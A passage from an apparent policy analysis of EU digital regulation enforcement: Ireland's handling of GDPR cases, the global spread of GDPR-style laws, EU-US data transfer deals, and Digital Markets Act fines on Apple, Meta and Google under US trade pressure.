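The GDPR is a closer parallel to an AI rule than a digital services tax, because complying with it can mean changing how a product works. It also has a longer record than the EU's newer digital laws. Since 2018 governments on several continents have borrowed from it, while privacy campaigners have complained that Ireland, which handles most of the largest cases, was slow and lenient. This reputation for weak enforcement evidently did not stop other countries from copying the text. It may have mattered more to companies, which seem to comply better where they expect a regulator to check.

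### One lead authority for each company

A company active in several EU countries answers mainly to the data protection authority of the country where it has its main EU base. This arrangement, called the one-stop-shop, spares companies 27 parallel investigations. Google, Meta, TikTok and X have their EU headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads the cases against them.

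The DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by vote, and the DPC must follow its ruling. When the DPC fined TikTok €530 million in 2025 over transfers of users' data to China, the other authorities raised no objections, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland fines TikTok €530 million for data transfers to China*. They had raised many in earlier cases. The DPC proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, but imposed €225 million in 2021 after the board's ruling. It proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States, but the board required one, and the resulting €1.2 billion fine, imposed in 2023, is still the largest under the GDPR.

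The other authorities can correct a draft but have little power to make the DPC produce one. One slow authority can therefore delay a case for the whole EU, and a foreign government that wanted fewer cases would need to influence one small country instead of 27. Some authorities have bypassed the DPC. In September 2025 the French regulator fined Google's Irish company €125 million over cookie consent, as GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *GOOGLE IRELAND LIMITED* records. It used French cookie rules, which the one-stop-shop does not cover.

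### Large fines, mostly unpaid

By September 2026 the DPC had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies had paid barely €20 million, or less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable, and the companies with the largest fines generally challenge them in court first. Ireland's High Court upheld TikTok's fine in June 2026 but told the DPC to reconsider its order suspending the company's data transfers to China, according to Stanciuc's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* (2026).

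The decisions themselves also take years.

| Case | Began | Decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, location data | Complaints from 2018 | September 2026 | €403 million |
| Tinder, users' requests for their data | January 2020 | November 2026 | €11 million |
| Meta, transfers to the US | August 2020 | May 2023 | €1.2 billion |
| TikTok, transfers to China | September 2021 | April 2025 | €530 million |

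Google challenged its fine in court within weeks, according to The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (2026).

The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 208 cross-border complaints concluded that year, up 43%, but only four large-scale inquiries. According to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission’s Annual Report*, 87 statutory inquiries were still open at year-end, 53 of them cross-border. The DPC issued ten final decisions in 2025. At that pace it would need almost nine years to clear the backlog, even if it opened no new inquiries.

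An unpaid fine can still affect a company. Meta's Irish unit has set aside €4 billion for data breach fines, according to The Irish Times' *Meta’s Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026). A long investigation can also change a company's conduct before it ends. Google changed how it processes user data before the DPC fined it, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). The sums collected therefore understate the law's effect, though a company that expects to wait eight years for a decision has a good reason to delay expensive changes.

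### Domestic delay or foreign pressure?

Most of the delay has domestic explanations, including procedure, the courts, the regulator's funding and the state's financial interests. The DPC had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and €29.12 million in funding for the year, all of it from the Irish state. Meta's Irish unit alone incurred a corporation tax charge of €478 million that year, more than sixteen times the regulator's funding. A government that depends on such companies for tax and jobs has little reason to pay for a more aggressive regulator. But fines go to the Irish exchequer once a court confirms them, so Ireland also stands to gain billions from enforcement, which makes it harder to explain the slow pace by self-interest alone.

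The WhatsApp case is better evidence of leniency than any budget figure, because other European regulators looked at the same facts in 2021 and wanted a much larger fine. This was long before the current American campaign. The Google complaints and the Tinder inquiry had also been pending for at least five years when Trump returned to office, so his threats cannot have caused most of either delay.

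Foreign pressure could still have influenced later decisions. LinkedIn and Meta accounted for 87% of the €652 million in fines that the DPC imposed in 2024, according to Irish Legal News' *Data Protection Commission imposed €652m in fines last year* (2025). In 2025, TikTok accounted for €530 million of the €530.8 million total, so all other companies, including American ones, were fined less than €1 million combined. This shift is consistent with the DPC having become afraid of Washington, but with four large inquiries concluded in a year, it could also have arisen by chance. The DPC then fined Google in September 2026, two months after Trump had announced an investigation of such fines, so any hesitation caused by American pressure did not last long.

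From April 2027, a separate EU regulation will limit most cross-border investigations to 15 months, with a possible one-year extension. It addresses the slow procedure but does not increase regulators' staff or shorten appeals.

### The text spreads

Sweden enacted the first national data privacy law in 1973. By March 2025, 172 countries had one, according to Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws* (2025). An average of 3.3 countries a year have adopted such laws over the whole period, rising to 5.4 a year since 2020. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries* counts only laws in effect, and its lower total still covers most of the world. Few countries still lack a law, and Greenleaf's *Global data privacy laws 2025* concludes for the first time that revisions of existing laws now matter more than new ones.

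These counts cover data privacy laws in general, and many of the 172 laws are older than the GDPR. Some later ones follow it closely. Albania's December 2024 law states that it is aligned with the GDPR, according to CEPA's map of the regulation's spread. Brazil's 2018 law has a similar structure to the GDPR. China's 2021 law borrows many of the GDPR's individual rights and its turnover-based fines, but adds state security reviews for some data exports. India's 2023 law differs more, giving the government broad powers to exempt its own agencies.

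The GDPR's spread accelerated in the same years that complaints about Ireland's enforcement were loudest. Enforcement may still have mattered, since more countries might have copied the law, or copied it more closely, if it had worked faster. But many governments copied it without waiting, even though a government that learned only from results would have had reason to wait.

The GDPR spread partly because the EU rewards countries that copy it. The law restricts exports of personal data, so a company in Europe usually needs special contracts or another legal safeguard to send data abroad. If the European Commission finds that a country's protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, it can issue an adequacy decision, which lets data flow there almost as freely as within the EU. CEPA says that countries adopt European-style laws partly to keep exchanging data with Europe and partly because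 they share its concerns.

Some governments changed their rules to get this reward. Japan added rules for data from the EU before its adequacy decision in 2019, and South Korea made its regulator more independent before getting its own in 2021. Brazil got its decision in January 2026. The incentive does not depend on how quickly Ireland fines Google, because a country without an adequacy decision bears the cost of the extra contracts either way. That would explain how the law spread despite its enforcement record.

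However, adequacy cannot be the whole explanation. Fewer than 20 countries and territories outside the EU have an adequacy decision, while more than 140 have a privacy law. Many of the others may hope for a decision, but the Commission must also check that the foreign regulator works effectively, and an effective regulator is much harder to achieve than a similar law. A government with no prospect of passing that test is more likely to be motivated by shared concerns and the GDPR's prestige.

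### What companies did outside the EU

The best-known study of the GDPR's effect on companies abroad is *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* by Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022). They followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR applied until six months after, and recorded each site's requests to outside companies, such as those that place advertisements or measure traffic. These requests fell substantially, including on websites that the GDPR did not legally bind. The fall was larger on less popular sites and for services that collect personal data. Google lost less business than its rivals and so gained market share.

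No European regulator had yet imposed a large GDPR fine when those six months ended, so the websites or their suppliers were responding to enforcement they expected. An advertising company that changes its software for European clients may change it for everyone, in which case a website owner in Chile could comply without having heard of the GDPR.

The GDPR's effect may not last. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. By the end of 2018 the overall reduction had disappeared, though use of advertising suppliers, the category that regulators examined most closely, remained lower. Websites may have relaxed when the expected wave of fines did not come. Some may also have found a lawful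 way to restore the suppliers, such as asking visitors for consent.

Many of those requests for consent were unlawful. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used common consent software and found that only 11.8% met three minimum legal requirements, such as making it as easy to refuse as to accept. Britain still applied the GDPR at the time, so this was poor compliance where the law already applied rather than a failure of the law to spread.

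Germany allows a more direct test of enforcement because each state has its own data protection authority and budget. In *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (2024), Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato analysed the privacy policies of German companies. After 2018 the companies disclosed more information, which the GDPR requires and which is easy to check. The GDPR also requires policies to be easy to read, but this is harder to enforce, and readability did not improve on average. Policies were more readable where the authority had a larger budget, while disclosure did not vary with budget. States with better-funded authorities may differ from the others in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with companies neglecting duties that nobody is likely to check.

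Facebook extended the GDPR's features beyond Europe without the law's legal force. In April 2018, a month before the law applied, Reuters reported that the company was moving about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to its American ones. Facebook said it would offer the same privacy settings everywhere, but the users it moved could no longer complain to the Irish regulator if it didn't. Microsoft, by contrast, promised to extend the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide. A count of companies that adopt European features would not distinguish between the two.

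### Data transfers to the United States

The EU has been most accommodating over transfers to the United States. American companies needed European data, and European companies relied on American cloud services. US surveillance law lets intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' data from American providers, but the European Commission has accepted US data protection as adequate three times. The EU's top court annulled the first two decisions because of US surveillance law and the lack of judicial remedies for Europeans. Both rulings followed complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer.

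| Agreement | Where Europeans could complain about surveillance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour (2000) | No special body | The court struck it down in 2015 (*Schrems I*) |
| Privacy Shield (2016) | An ombudsperson in the US State Department | The court struck it down in 2020 (*Schrems II*) |
| Data Privacy Framework (2023) | A Data Protection Review Court within the US Justice Department | In force, with an appeal pending |

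The Commission accepted the first agreement about 25 years before the current tariff threats, so this is not backing down in the strict sense. But its decisions did soften the effect of enforcement. When the DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023, it also ordered the company to stop sending data to the United States within five months. The Commission approved the third agreement in July, so Meta never had to stop.

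The United States did make concessions in return, each time after a court ruling had left the Commission unable to accept the old terms. After the first ruling, Congress gave citizens of allied countries a limited right to sue over misuse of their records, and the government created the ombudsperson. After the second, President Biden issued an executive order that limited surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and created the review court. The Commission gained leverage from judges it did not control, much as in the worked example of a legally constrained regulator.

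The changes did not alter the core of American surveillance law. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the main provision for collecting foreigners' communications from American providers. Congress extended it in 2024 and widened the range of companies that must help. Rijo reported in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (2026) that a renewal in March 2026 lets officials compel such help until March 2027, while Congress considers extending the law again.

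noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, published by the campaign group that Schrems founded, calls the 2023 agreement largely a copy of its predecessors. It points out that the review court exists only because of an executive order, which Trump could change at any moment. A bolder Commission might have held out for a statute. But Congress had shown little interest in passing one, and an interruption of transfers would have hurt European companies as well as American ones. The most that the record supports is that repeated acceptance gave the United States little reason to offer anything more durable.

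On 3 September 2025, the EU's General Court dismissed the first challenge to the third agreement, brought by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. The National Law Review noted that the court appears to have judged American law as it stood in July 2023, and so did not consider anything Trump had changed since. Latombe appealed to the EU's top court on 31 October 2025, and the United States is a party to that case, according to EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025).

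A more serious problem arose in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the agreement, and EU law requires independent oversight of data protection. By noyb's count, the European Commission's decision relies on the FTC 259 times. In July the European Data Protection Board asked the European Commission to review the agreement.

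EU and US officials said in November that they saw no threat to the Data Privacy Framework, as Duball reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (2026). Alex Greenstein, the American official responsible, argued that the FTC is still obliged to enforce the law and that it receives few complaints. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the agreement, not government access to data, and that its effects were under "ongoing assessment". More than 3,700 organisations now take part, which makes withdrawal harder every year. Schrems told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, in August that his lawyers were drafting another challenge.

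If the Commission keeps the agreement after losing a safeguard it had relied on, American negotiators can reasonably conclude that its conditions are flexible. Other countries could conclude the same, and might resent that the United States has the benefits of adequacy without a comprehensive federal privacy law, while Japan had to write extra rules. So far there is no sign that this has discouraged other countries from adopting privacy laws, since the number of countries with such laws grew faster after 2020 than before.

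### The proposal to loosen the GDPR

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package it expected to save businesses €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The most disputed change would have narrowed the definition of personal data. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the records to a research company. Under the proposal, those records might no longer have counted as personal data in the company's hands, even though the hospital could still identify every patient.

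The member states rejected that change. The position they agreed on 21 October 2026 keeps the existing definition, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026), and would reduce the number of cookie banners. It would also make training AI on personal data easier. Under a draft from earlier that month, companies that met certain standards would not need people's consent, although people could object. The group noyb considers this a massive loophole and titled its response *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies*.

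None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and its negotiations with the member states can begin only after that. Its two lead negotiators have more than 1,500 amendments to work through and disagree about what the changes should achieve. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, quotes the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand as refusing any compromise on data protection and the conservative Aura Salla as demanding real deregulation.

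Schrems called the original proposal "a gift to U.S. Big Tech", according to IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*. American AI companies would certainly benefit from easier training, but that does not show that Washington asked for the change, and the American demands of 2025 concerned the DMA and DSA. The strongest push came from Germany, which delayed a vote in the autumn to propose exempting certain low-risk businesses, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR altogether. That exemption would help small German businesses far more than Google. Spain, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to the AI provision. Such disagreements among member states look like domestic politics.

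Industry's complaint about enforcement is nearly the reverse of noyb's. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues that regulators have stretched the GDPR into a "law of everything" and would read any new exemptions narrowly, because the omnibus package leaves the enforcement system unchanged. A regulator can be both slow and strict, and a company waiting years for an answer may suffer from both.

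No country that copied the GDPR has visibly retreated in response to the proposal. In the months around it, India issued the rules that bring its law into force, Bangladesh and the Gambia adopted or considered new laws, and Ecuador and Indonesia set up new agencies, according to IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*. This is weak evidence, because most of these plans predate the proposal and the EU has not yet made any change for other countries to follow. Britain, which inherited the GDPR when it left the EU, loosened its version in June 2025, five months before the Commission proposed to do the same, and the Commission still renewed Britain's adequacy decision.

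### What carries over to AI rules

The GDPR's spread probably makes the AI Act's prospects look better than they are, because the AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's adequacy decisions. A Brazilian company that sells a hiring system in Europe must meet the EU's requirements itself, even if Brazil passes an identical law. Governments may still copy the AI Act because they share its aims or admire its model, but they have less to gain from copying it than they did from copying the GDPR.

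Enforcement of the AI Act is also organised differently from that of the GDPR. The Commission supervises general-purpose AI models, so a slow authority in Dublin cannot hold up those cases. But the Commission also negotiates tariffs with Washington, so it has a trade deal to protect, which Ireland's data protection regulator does not. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, and their budgets will differ as those of the German states do. If companies respond as they did to the GDPR, they will publish the documents that anyone can check and do less about duties that take an inspection to verify, such as testing whether a hiring system treats applicants fairly.

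## The Digital Markets Act: fines under threat of tariffs

The European Commission also enforces the DMA. A proposed fine on Apple goes before all the commissioners, including the trade commissioner, who may be about to ask the Americans for lower car tariffs. According to press reports, the Commission twice postponed a decision against American companies in 2025 at a delicate moment in the trade talks. It issued both decisions soon afterwards, one only four days late. In July 2026 it fined Google again, despite a warning from the US Trade Representative.

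### How a case runs, and where officials have a choice

According to Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, a company must notify the Commission within two months of reaching the DMA's thresholds. The financial threshold is €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover for three years, or a market value of €75 billion. The user threshold is 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, also for three years. After notification, the Commission has 45 working days to designate the company as a gatekeeper. It can also designate a company that misses the thresholds, but only after a market investigation. A designated company has six months to comply.

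If the Commission doubts that a gatekeeper is complying, it can choose between two procedures. A specification decision sets out the technical steps the company must take and carries no fine. The Commission used one in early 2025 to make Apple open the iPhone and iPad to competing technologies. The harsher procedure is a non-compliance investigation, in which the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings, the company inspects the file and replies, and the commissioners adopt a final decision. Under the DMA, the Commission should try to finish within 12 months, but there is no consequence if it takes longer.

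A fine under the Digital Markets Act can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or 20% if the company repeats a similar breach within eight years. The Act sets no minimum, so officials set the amount after weighing the gravity, duration and recurrence of the breach. If the company still does not comply, the Commission can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, but officials also judge whether the company's changes are good enough.

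Foreign pressure could therefore delay a decision, reduce a fine or make regulators more lenient about what counts as compliance, all without any change in the law. Outsiders would find the leniency hardest to notice.

### Apple and Meta, April 2025

On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, the first fines under the DMA. Apple had restricted app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store (Munch, 2025, *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*). Meta had made Facebook and Instagram users choose between letting it combine their personal data for advertising and paying a monthly fee. The DMA requires Meta to offer them an equivalent service that uses less of their data. The finding against Meta covered only March to November 2024, because Meta then introduced a version with less personalised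 advertising, which the Commission was still assessing.

Munch notes that the Commission also decided in Meta's favor that day, releasing Facebook Marketplace from the DMA because it had fewer than 10,000 business users.

Teresa Ribera, the competition chief, had set herself a March deadline for the fines but told lawmakers on 8 April that they would be late. The Commission planned to announce the decisions on Tuesday 15 April and told at least one of the companies so, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Engadget's *EU regulators reportedly delayed Apple and Meta penalty announcements*. The Commission postponed the announcement shortly before Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič met American officials in Washington on Monday 14 April. A Commission spokesperson replied that the technical work was complete but that no date had been announced. AppleInsider's *EU insists Trump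 won't make it back off Apple* reported that the EU also denied holding back for fear of reprisals.

The spokesperson's reply does little to support the denial. Once the technical work was complete, the only remaining reasons to wait were political or administrative, and the trade talks are the obvious likely reason for the last week of the delay. They explain the missed March deadline less well, since investigations often run late.

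The size of the fines is harder to attribute, because any of several factors could have produced the same figures. *EU To Issue Minimal Fines To Apple And Meta To Avoid Retaliation*, a March 2025 report carried by Fidelity, predicted small fines because the Commission wanted to avoid a clash with Washington, the DMA was new, the companies were likely to sue, and the commissioners who had taken office in December cared more about compliance than about large penalties.

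The White House called the fines a "novel form of economic extortion", according to the legal journal eucrim. In *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed the decisions but doubted that such low fines would change the companies' behaviour.

### Four days in September 2025

The best-documented case of trade pressure on a European decision arose under ordinary competition law, not the DMA. Ribera planned to announce a fine on Google on 1 September 2025 over its advertising technology, the systems that buy and sell space for online advertisements. *Google's adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions* (Crofts, Vasant and Hirst, 2025) reported that the Commission shelved the announcement hours beforehand, after opposition from Šefčovič and lobbying from Washington.

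Google had heard on the Friday that the fine was coming, and three sources blamed the delay on Šefčovič's questions about Ribera's decision, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025). The EU was still waiting for the United States to lower its car tariff as promised. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Adtech Fine Delayed as EU Frets Over Trump Backlash* (2025) reported that senior figures outside the competition team worried about both the severity and the timing of the decision. An official told AFP that Šefčovič had "hit the red button" (*EU trade chief stalls Google fine after Trump threats*, 2025).

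The Commission denied the story, saying that the investigation was "still ongoing" and that it had taken no decision (Agence Europe, *European Commission denies that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has intervened*). Šefčovič was less categorical. He backed the investigation but defended the use of internal procedures as "nothing out of the ordinary" (Crofts, 2025, *Šefčovič says ‘procedures exist for a reason’ after blocking EU’s Google fine*).

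On Friday 5 September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion and gave it 60 days to explain how it would end its conflicts of interest (European Commission, *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology*, 2025). The Commission is very unlikely to have reached a decision of that size by Friday if it was still investigating on Tuesday. The denial was probably accurate only in the formal sense that the commissioners had not yet voted.

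Trump called the fine "discriminatory" (Tamsut, 2025, *European Commission fines Google in ad-tech antitrust case*) and threatened a Section 301 case. The charge of discrimination is weaker here than in most of these disputes, because an American judge had separately found that Google illegally monopolised advertising-technology markets. Washington still lowered the car tariff later that month, backdated to 1 August, and the retaliation that officials had feared most did not come.

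Opinions differ on how much harm the delay did. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the German government on competition, called it an alarming precedent for the independence of European enforcement. *Blackmail or realpolitik?* (Di Sario, 2025) cites analysts who thought it was good strategy. The four-day delay made no real difference to Google, but it showed future lobbyists that the trade commissioner could stop a competition decision on the morning of its announcement. It also showed that such an intervention would leak at once and might last less than a week.

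### Google, July 2026

The Commission opened DMA cases against Apple, Meta and Google in March 2024. It fined Apple and Meta after 13 months but took 28 months to fine Google, including 16 after it sent Google its preliminary findings. *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes two decisions of 23 July 2026. One fined Google €460 million for ranking its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services above those of rivals in search results. The other fined it €430 million because Google Play restricted developers from directing customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, much as Apple had done.

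The long wait overlaps almost entirely with the trade dispute. The Commission issued its preliminary findings two weeks before Trump announced his worldwide tariffs, and it imposed the fine a month after the EU ratified its side of the trade deal. An official who wanted to protect the deal would have chosen a similar schedule. But by the Commission's account, Google was proposing and testing changes to its search pages throughout a "constructive dialogue", which could also explain the wait. No leak like that of September 2025 shows which explanation is correct.

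The Commission fined Google in July 2026 as the US administration was announcing tariffs on more than 60 countries. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had already warned the EU against penalising American technology companies, according to Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026). The timing suggests that officials were no longer trying to avoid provoking Washington. However, the same article describes an "off-ramp" in the decision, because the Commission credited Google with "substantial progress towards compliance" on search. The Commission may have been rewarding real changes or preparing for a lenient finding later. Talks continue over Google's AI-generated search answers, and the Commission's treatment of those answers should be more informative than the fine.

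### How small the fines are

Fines under competition law and the DMA have the same basic ceiling, 10% of worldwide turnover, so they can be compared. The percentages below are approximate and are based on each company's published revenue for the previous financial year.

| Decision | Law | Fine | Share of the 10% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Android (July 2018) | Competition law | €4.34 billion | 46% |
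| Apple, music-streaming apps (March 2024) | Competition law | €1.8 billion | 5% |
| Meta, Marketplace (November 2024) | Competition law | €798 million | 6% |
| Apple, App Store (April 2025) | DMA | €500 million | 1.5% |
| Meta, personal data (April 2025) | DMA | €200 million | 1.4% |
| Google, advertising technology (September 2025) | Competition law | €2.95 billion | 10% |
| Google, search (July 2026) | DMA | €460 million | 1.3% |
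| Google, Play (July 2026) | DMA | €430 million | 1.2% |

Every DMA fine is below 2% of the ceiling, which seems to support the view that the Commission held back. But the antitrust fine over advertising technology, from the same political period, was a larger share of the ceiling than the 2024 antitrust fines on Apple and Meta, which came before Trump returned to office. Anyone who attributes the low DMA fines to fear of Washington would have to explain why the Commission went easy under the DMA but not under antitrust law.

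Duration explains part of the difference. Apple's conduct in the music-streaming case lasted almost nine years, so that fine works out at about €200 million a year. The DMA's duties began to apply in March 2024, so Apple's breach had lasted at most 13 and a half months by the 2025 decision. The DMA fine therefore comes to at least €440 million a year for similar conduct. The comparison is crude, because most of the 2024 fine was a lump sum meant to deter, but it makes it hard to argue that the Commission obviously cut Apple's DMA fine.

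Google's Play fine looks more lenient than Apple's. If the breach lasted from March 2024 until the decision, the fine comes to about €180 million a year, well under half of Apple's rate for much the same offence. Google may have earned less from the practice, and it had changed some of its terms before the decision. The Commission may also have been more cautious in 2026 than in 2025. It published no calculation from which readers could determine which of these explanations is right.

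The fines are also only part of the penalty, perhaps the smaller part. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, complained that the order to change its business model amounted to a "multibillion-dollar tariff", according to the Associated Press' *The European Union hits Apple and Meta with 700 million euros* (2025). Kaplan had strong reason to exaggerate, but a Commission that wanted to limit the political damage and keep the substance of the law would combine modest fines with strict orders.

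### The American response, and what it has cost so far

The campaign for a trade case against the DMA began before the Google fine. On 21 July 2026, Stanciuc reported in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (2026) that 25 members of Congress had requested, in a letter, a Section 301 investigation of the DMA and DSA. Two days later, Greer warned that the fine "creates uncertainty" for the trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). He also objected to two other recent DMA actions, on Android and search, which he considered a "de facto forced technology transfer". A smaller fine would not have resolved that objection, because it concerns what the DMA makes Google share.

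Trump announced the investigation on 24 July. He wrote that the penalties "will be entirely reversed" and predicted a substantial tariff "at the earliest possible moment" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

It is unclear whether the Section 301 investigation formally exists. A social media post does not open one, and news coverage up to early December 2026 mentions neither a USTR notice nor a request for consultations. NewsIreland.EU's *US threatens EU with new tariffs* (2026) notes that the administration's November tariff proposal is based on the overcapacity investigation. The proposal adds no tariffs in response to the fines.

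The Commission kept enforcing the DMA, and so far the United States has responded mostly with threats. The most likely exception is the 50% tariff on steel and aluminium, which Lutnick had offered to ease in exchange for looser digital rules. European steelmakers may therefore be losing money because of the DMA, though accounts of it don't mention them. A Section 301 tariff could also still come, since such cases take months.

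The alternative reading is that the Commission trimmed enforcement to limit retaliation. The evidence for this is good on the timing of decisions but much weaker on the size of fines. On two occasions, several reports or the Commission's own statements indicate that it held back a finished decision to wait for a trade meeting or a tariff cut. Leaving aside any cases the Commission never opened, pressure delayed decisions and may have lowered some fines, but it did not stop a case that had reached the final stage.

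The credibility of American threats is also at stake. Trump threatened a Section 301 case over the advertising-technology fine in September 2025 and threatened another ten months later. If the second threat also comes to nothing, European officials will have less reason to postpone a decision next time.

### What the companies did

The gatekeepers have redesigned their products, slowly and with complaints, which they would have little reason to do if they expected the Commission to give way. Apple claimed in 2025 to have spent "hundreds of thousands of engineering hours" on the DMA, and it changed its European App Store terms that June, as its deadline to comply arrived. Meta agreed in December 2025 to offer Europeans a new choice of less personalised advertising. Both waited until daily penalties were close, which suggests that they take the Commission's orders seriously but not the investigations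 that precede them.

Google says it had to remove live prices and availability for hotels, flights and restaurants from its European search results to comply with the Act. *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search* (Rao, 2026) reports Google's claim that bookings fell significantly after the change. If so, helping rival search services has hurt hotels and travellers, who would benefit somewhat if the Commission retreated. Google has an interest in making this claim, but it would not have removed features it considers valuable if it had expected Washington to protect it from enforcement.

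Other companies have held features back. In June 2024 Apple said it would not release several new features in the EU that year because of the DMA, including its AI features and a way to control an iPhone from a Mac. It brought the AI features to European iPhones in April 2025. Withholding a product loses sales, so it makes sense only if the company thinks the rules will be enforced. It also gives customers a reason to resent the law, and Apple may have valued that as much as avoiding legal risk.

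The appeals are harder to interpret. Apple and Meta both said they would challenge their DMA fines, and Google said it would challenge the advertising-technology fine. Even a company confident of political rescue, which would not need to sue, might do so because a lawsuit costs little compared with the fine and a favourable trade deal might arrive before the judgment. On 2 July 2026 the EU's top court upheld the Android fine, eight years after the Commission imposed it, at a slightly reduced €4.125 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026). Companies seem to use every route at once. After Trump announced his investigation, a Google spokesperson stressed how hard the company had worked to comply with the DMA and thanked the US government for its engagement.

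Nearly all these changes apply only in Europe, as Siegmann and Anderljung had expected in 2022. A retreat by the Commission could therefore do little to reduce companies' worldwide adoption of the DMA. This reasoning does not cover the DMA's influence on other countries' platform laws.

### Cloud services, and the charge of overreach

On 8 December 2026 the Commission extended the DMA to cloud computing by designating Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, which rent computing power and software to other businesses. Amazon and Microsoft were already gatekeepers for other services, so the decision adds no new companies. Neither cloud service had met the DMA's thresholds, partly because cloud providers sell mostly to businesses and their individual users are hard to count. The Commission therefore used a market investigation to designate them.

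The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, objected the same day. It argued that using the DMA in this way "undermines the European Commission's credibility" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), whereas the usual worry is that backing down does so. According to the Chamber, the law was meant to address other businesses' dependence on a service to reach consumers, and they do not depend on cloud services for this. If a cloud company abuses its position, the Chamber wants the Commission to prove it under ordinary competition law.

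The Commission's reasons for the designation address part of this. In *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, it found that businesses in travel, healthcare, finance and retail run their consumer services on AWS and Azure and have trouble leaving because of proprietary technical features. The category itself comes from the DMA, which lists cloud computing among the services it covers. A more direct answer is the German Monopolies Commission's warning in September 2025 that a trade commissioner holding up a fine endangered credible enforcement.

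The two sides mean different things by credibility. For the Chamber, the Commission is credible if companies can trust it to apply a law predictably and for its stated purpose. The Monopolies Commission is concerned with whether the Commission will act when its own investigation shows that it should. A regulator can fail in both ways, and a designation that people in Washington see as overreach may still convince companies that the Commission will use its powers.

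The Chamber has a stronger point when it says the DMA suits cloud services poorly. Kirkwood observes that legislators wrote few of the DMA's duties with cloud services in mind, although the rules on switching and on moving data should apply. In November 2025 the Commission opened a third investigation, into whether the DMA can deal with unfair practices in cloud computing, and it designated AWS and Azure before that investigation was finished. If the investigation concludes that the duties fit badly, the Commission will have provoked Washington over rules that do little for European cloud customers.

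## Platform competition laws in South Korea and other countries

Several governments had begun drafting their own versions of the DMA before the Commission fined anyone under it. *The Spread of DMA-Like Competition Policies around the World*, a survey by CSIS, a Washington think tank critical of such laws, calls the DMA the default model for digital competition policy. By October 2026 the model was attracting fewer countries. CCIA (2026), which lobbies for large technology companies, counted 14 jurisdictions outside the EU that had considered a similar framework. Eleven had turned away from it or adopted something much narrower, CCIA expected two more to propose narrower rules, and only one was still pursuing a law like the DMA.

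Critics of backing down would predict this, but the EU had hardly backed down on the DMA. It had postponed some fines and then imposed them. Meanwhile, the United States was directly pressing the countries that were imitating the DMA. In South Korea, the best-documented case, the head of the competition authority said publicly that trade talks were delaying the bill.

### Two South Korean bills

President Lee Jae-myung promised an "Online Platform Act" in his 2025 election campaign. The name covers two kinds of bill, which the Korean news agency News1 (2026) describes. The monopoly bill deals with large platforms that abuse their market power, for example by ranking their own products first or tying one service to another. The government would designate the platforms and ban such practices in advance, as under the DMA.

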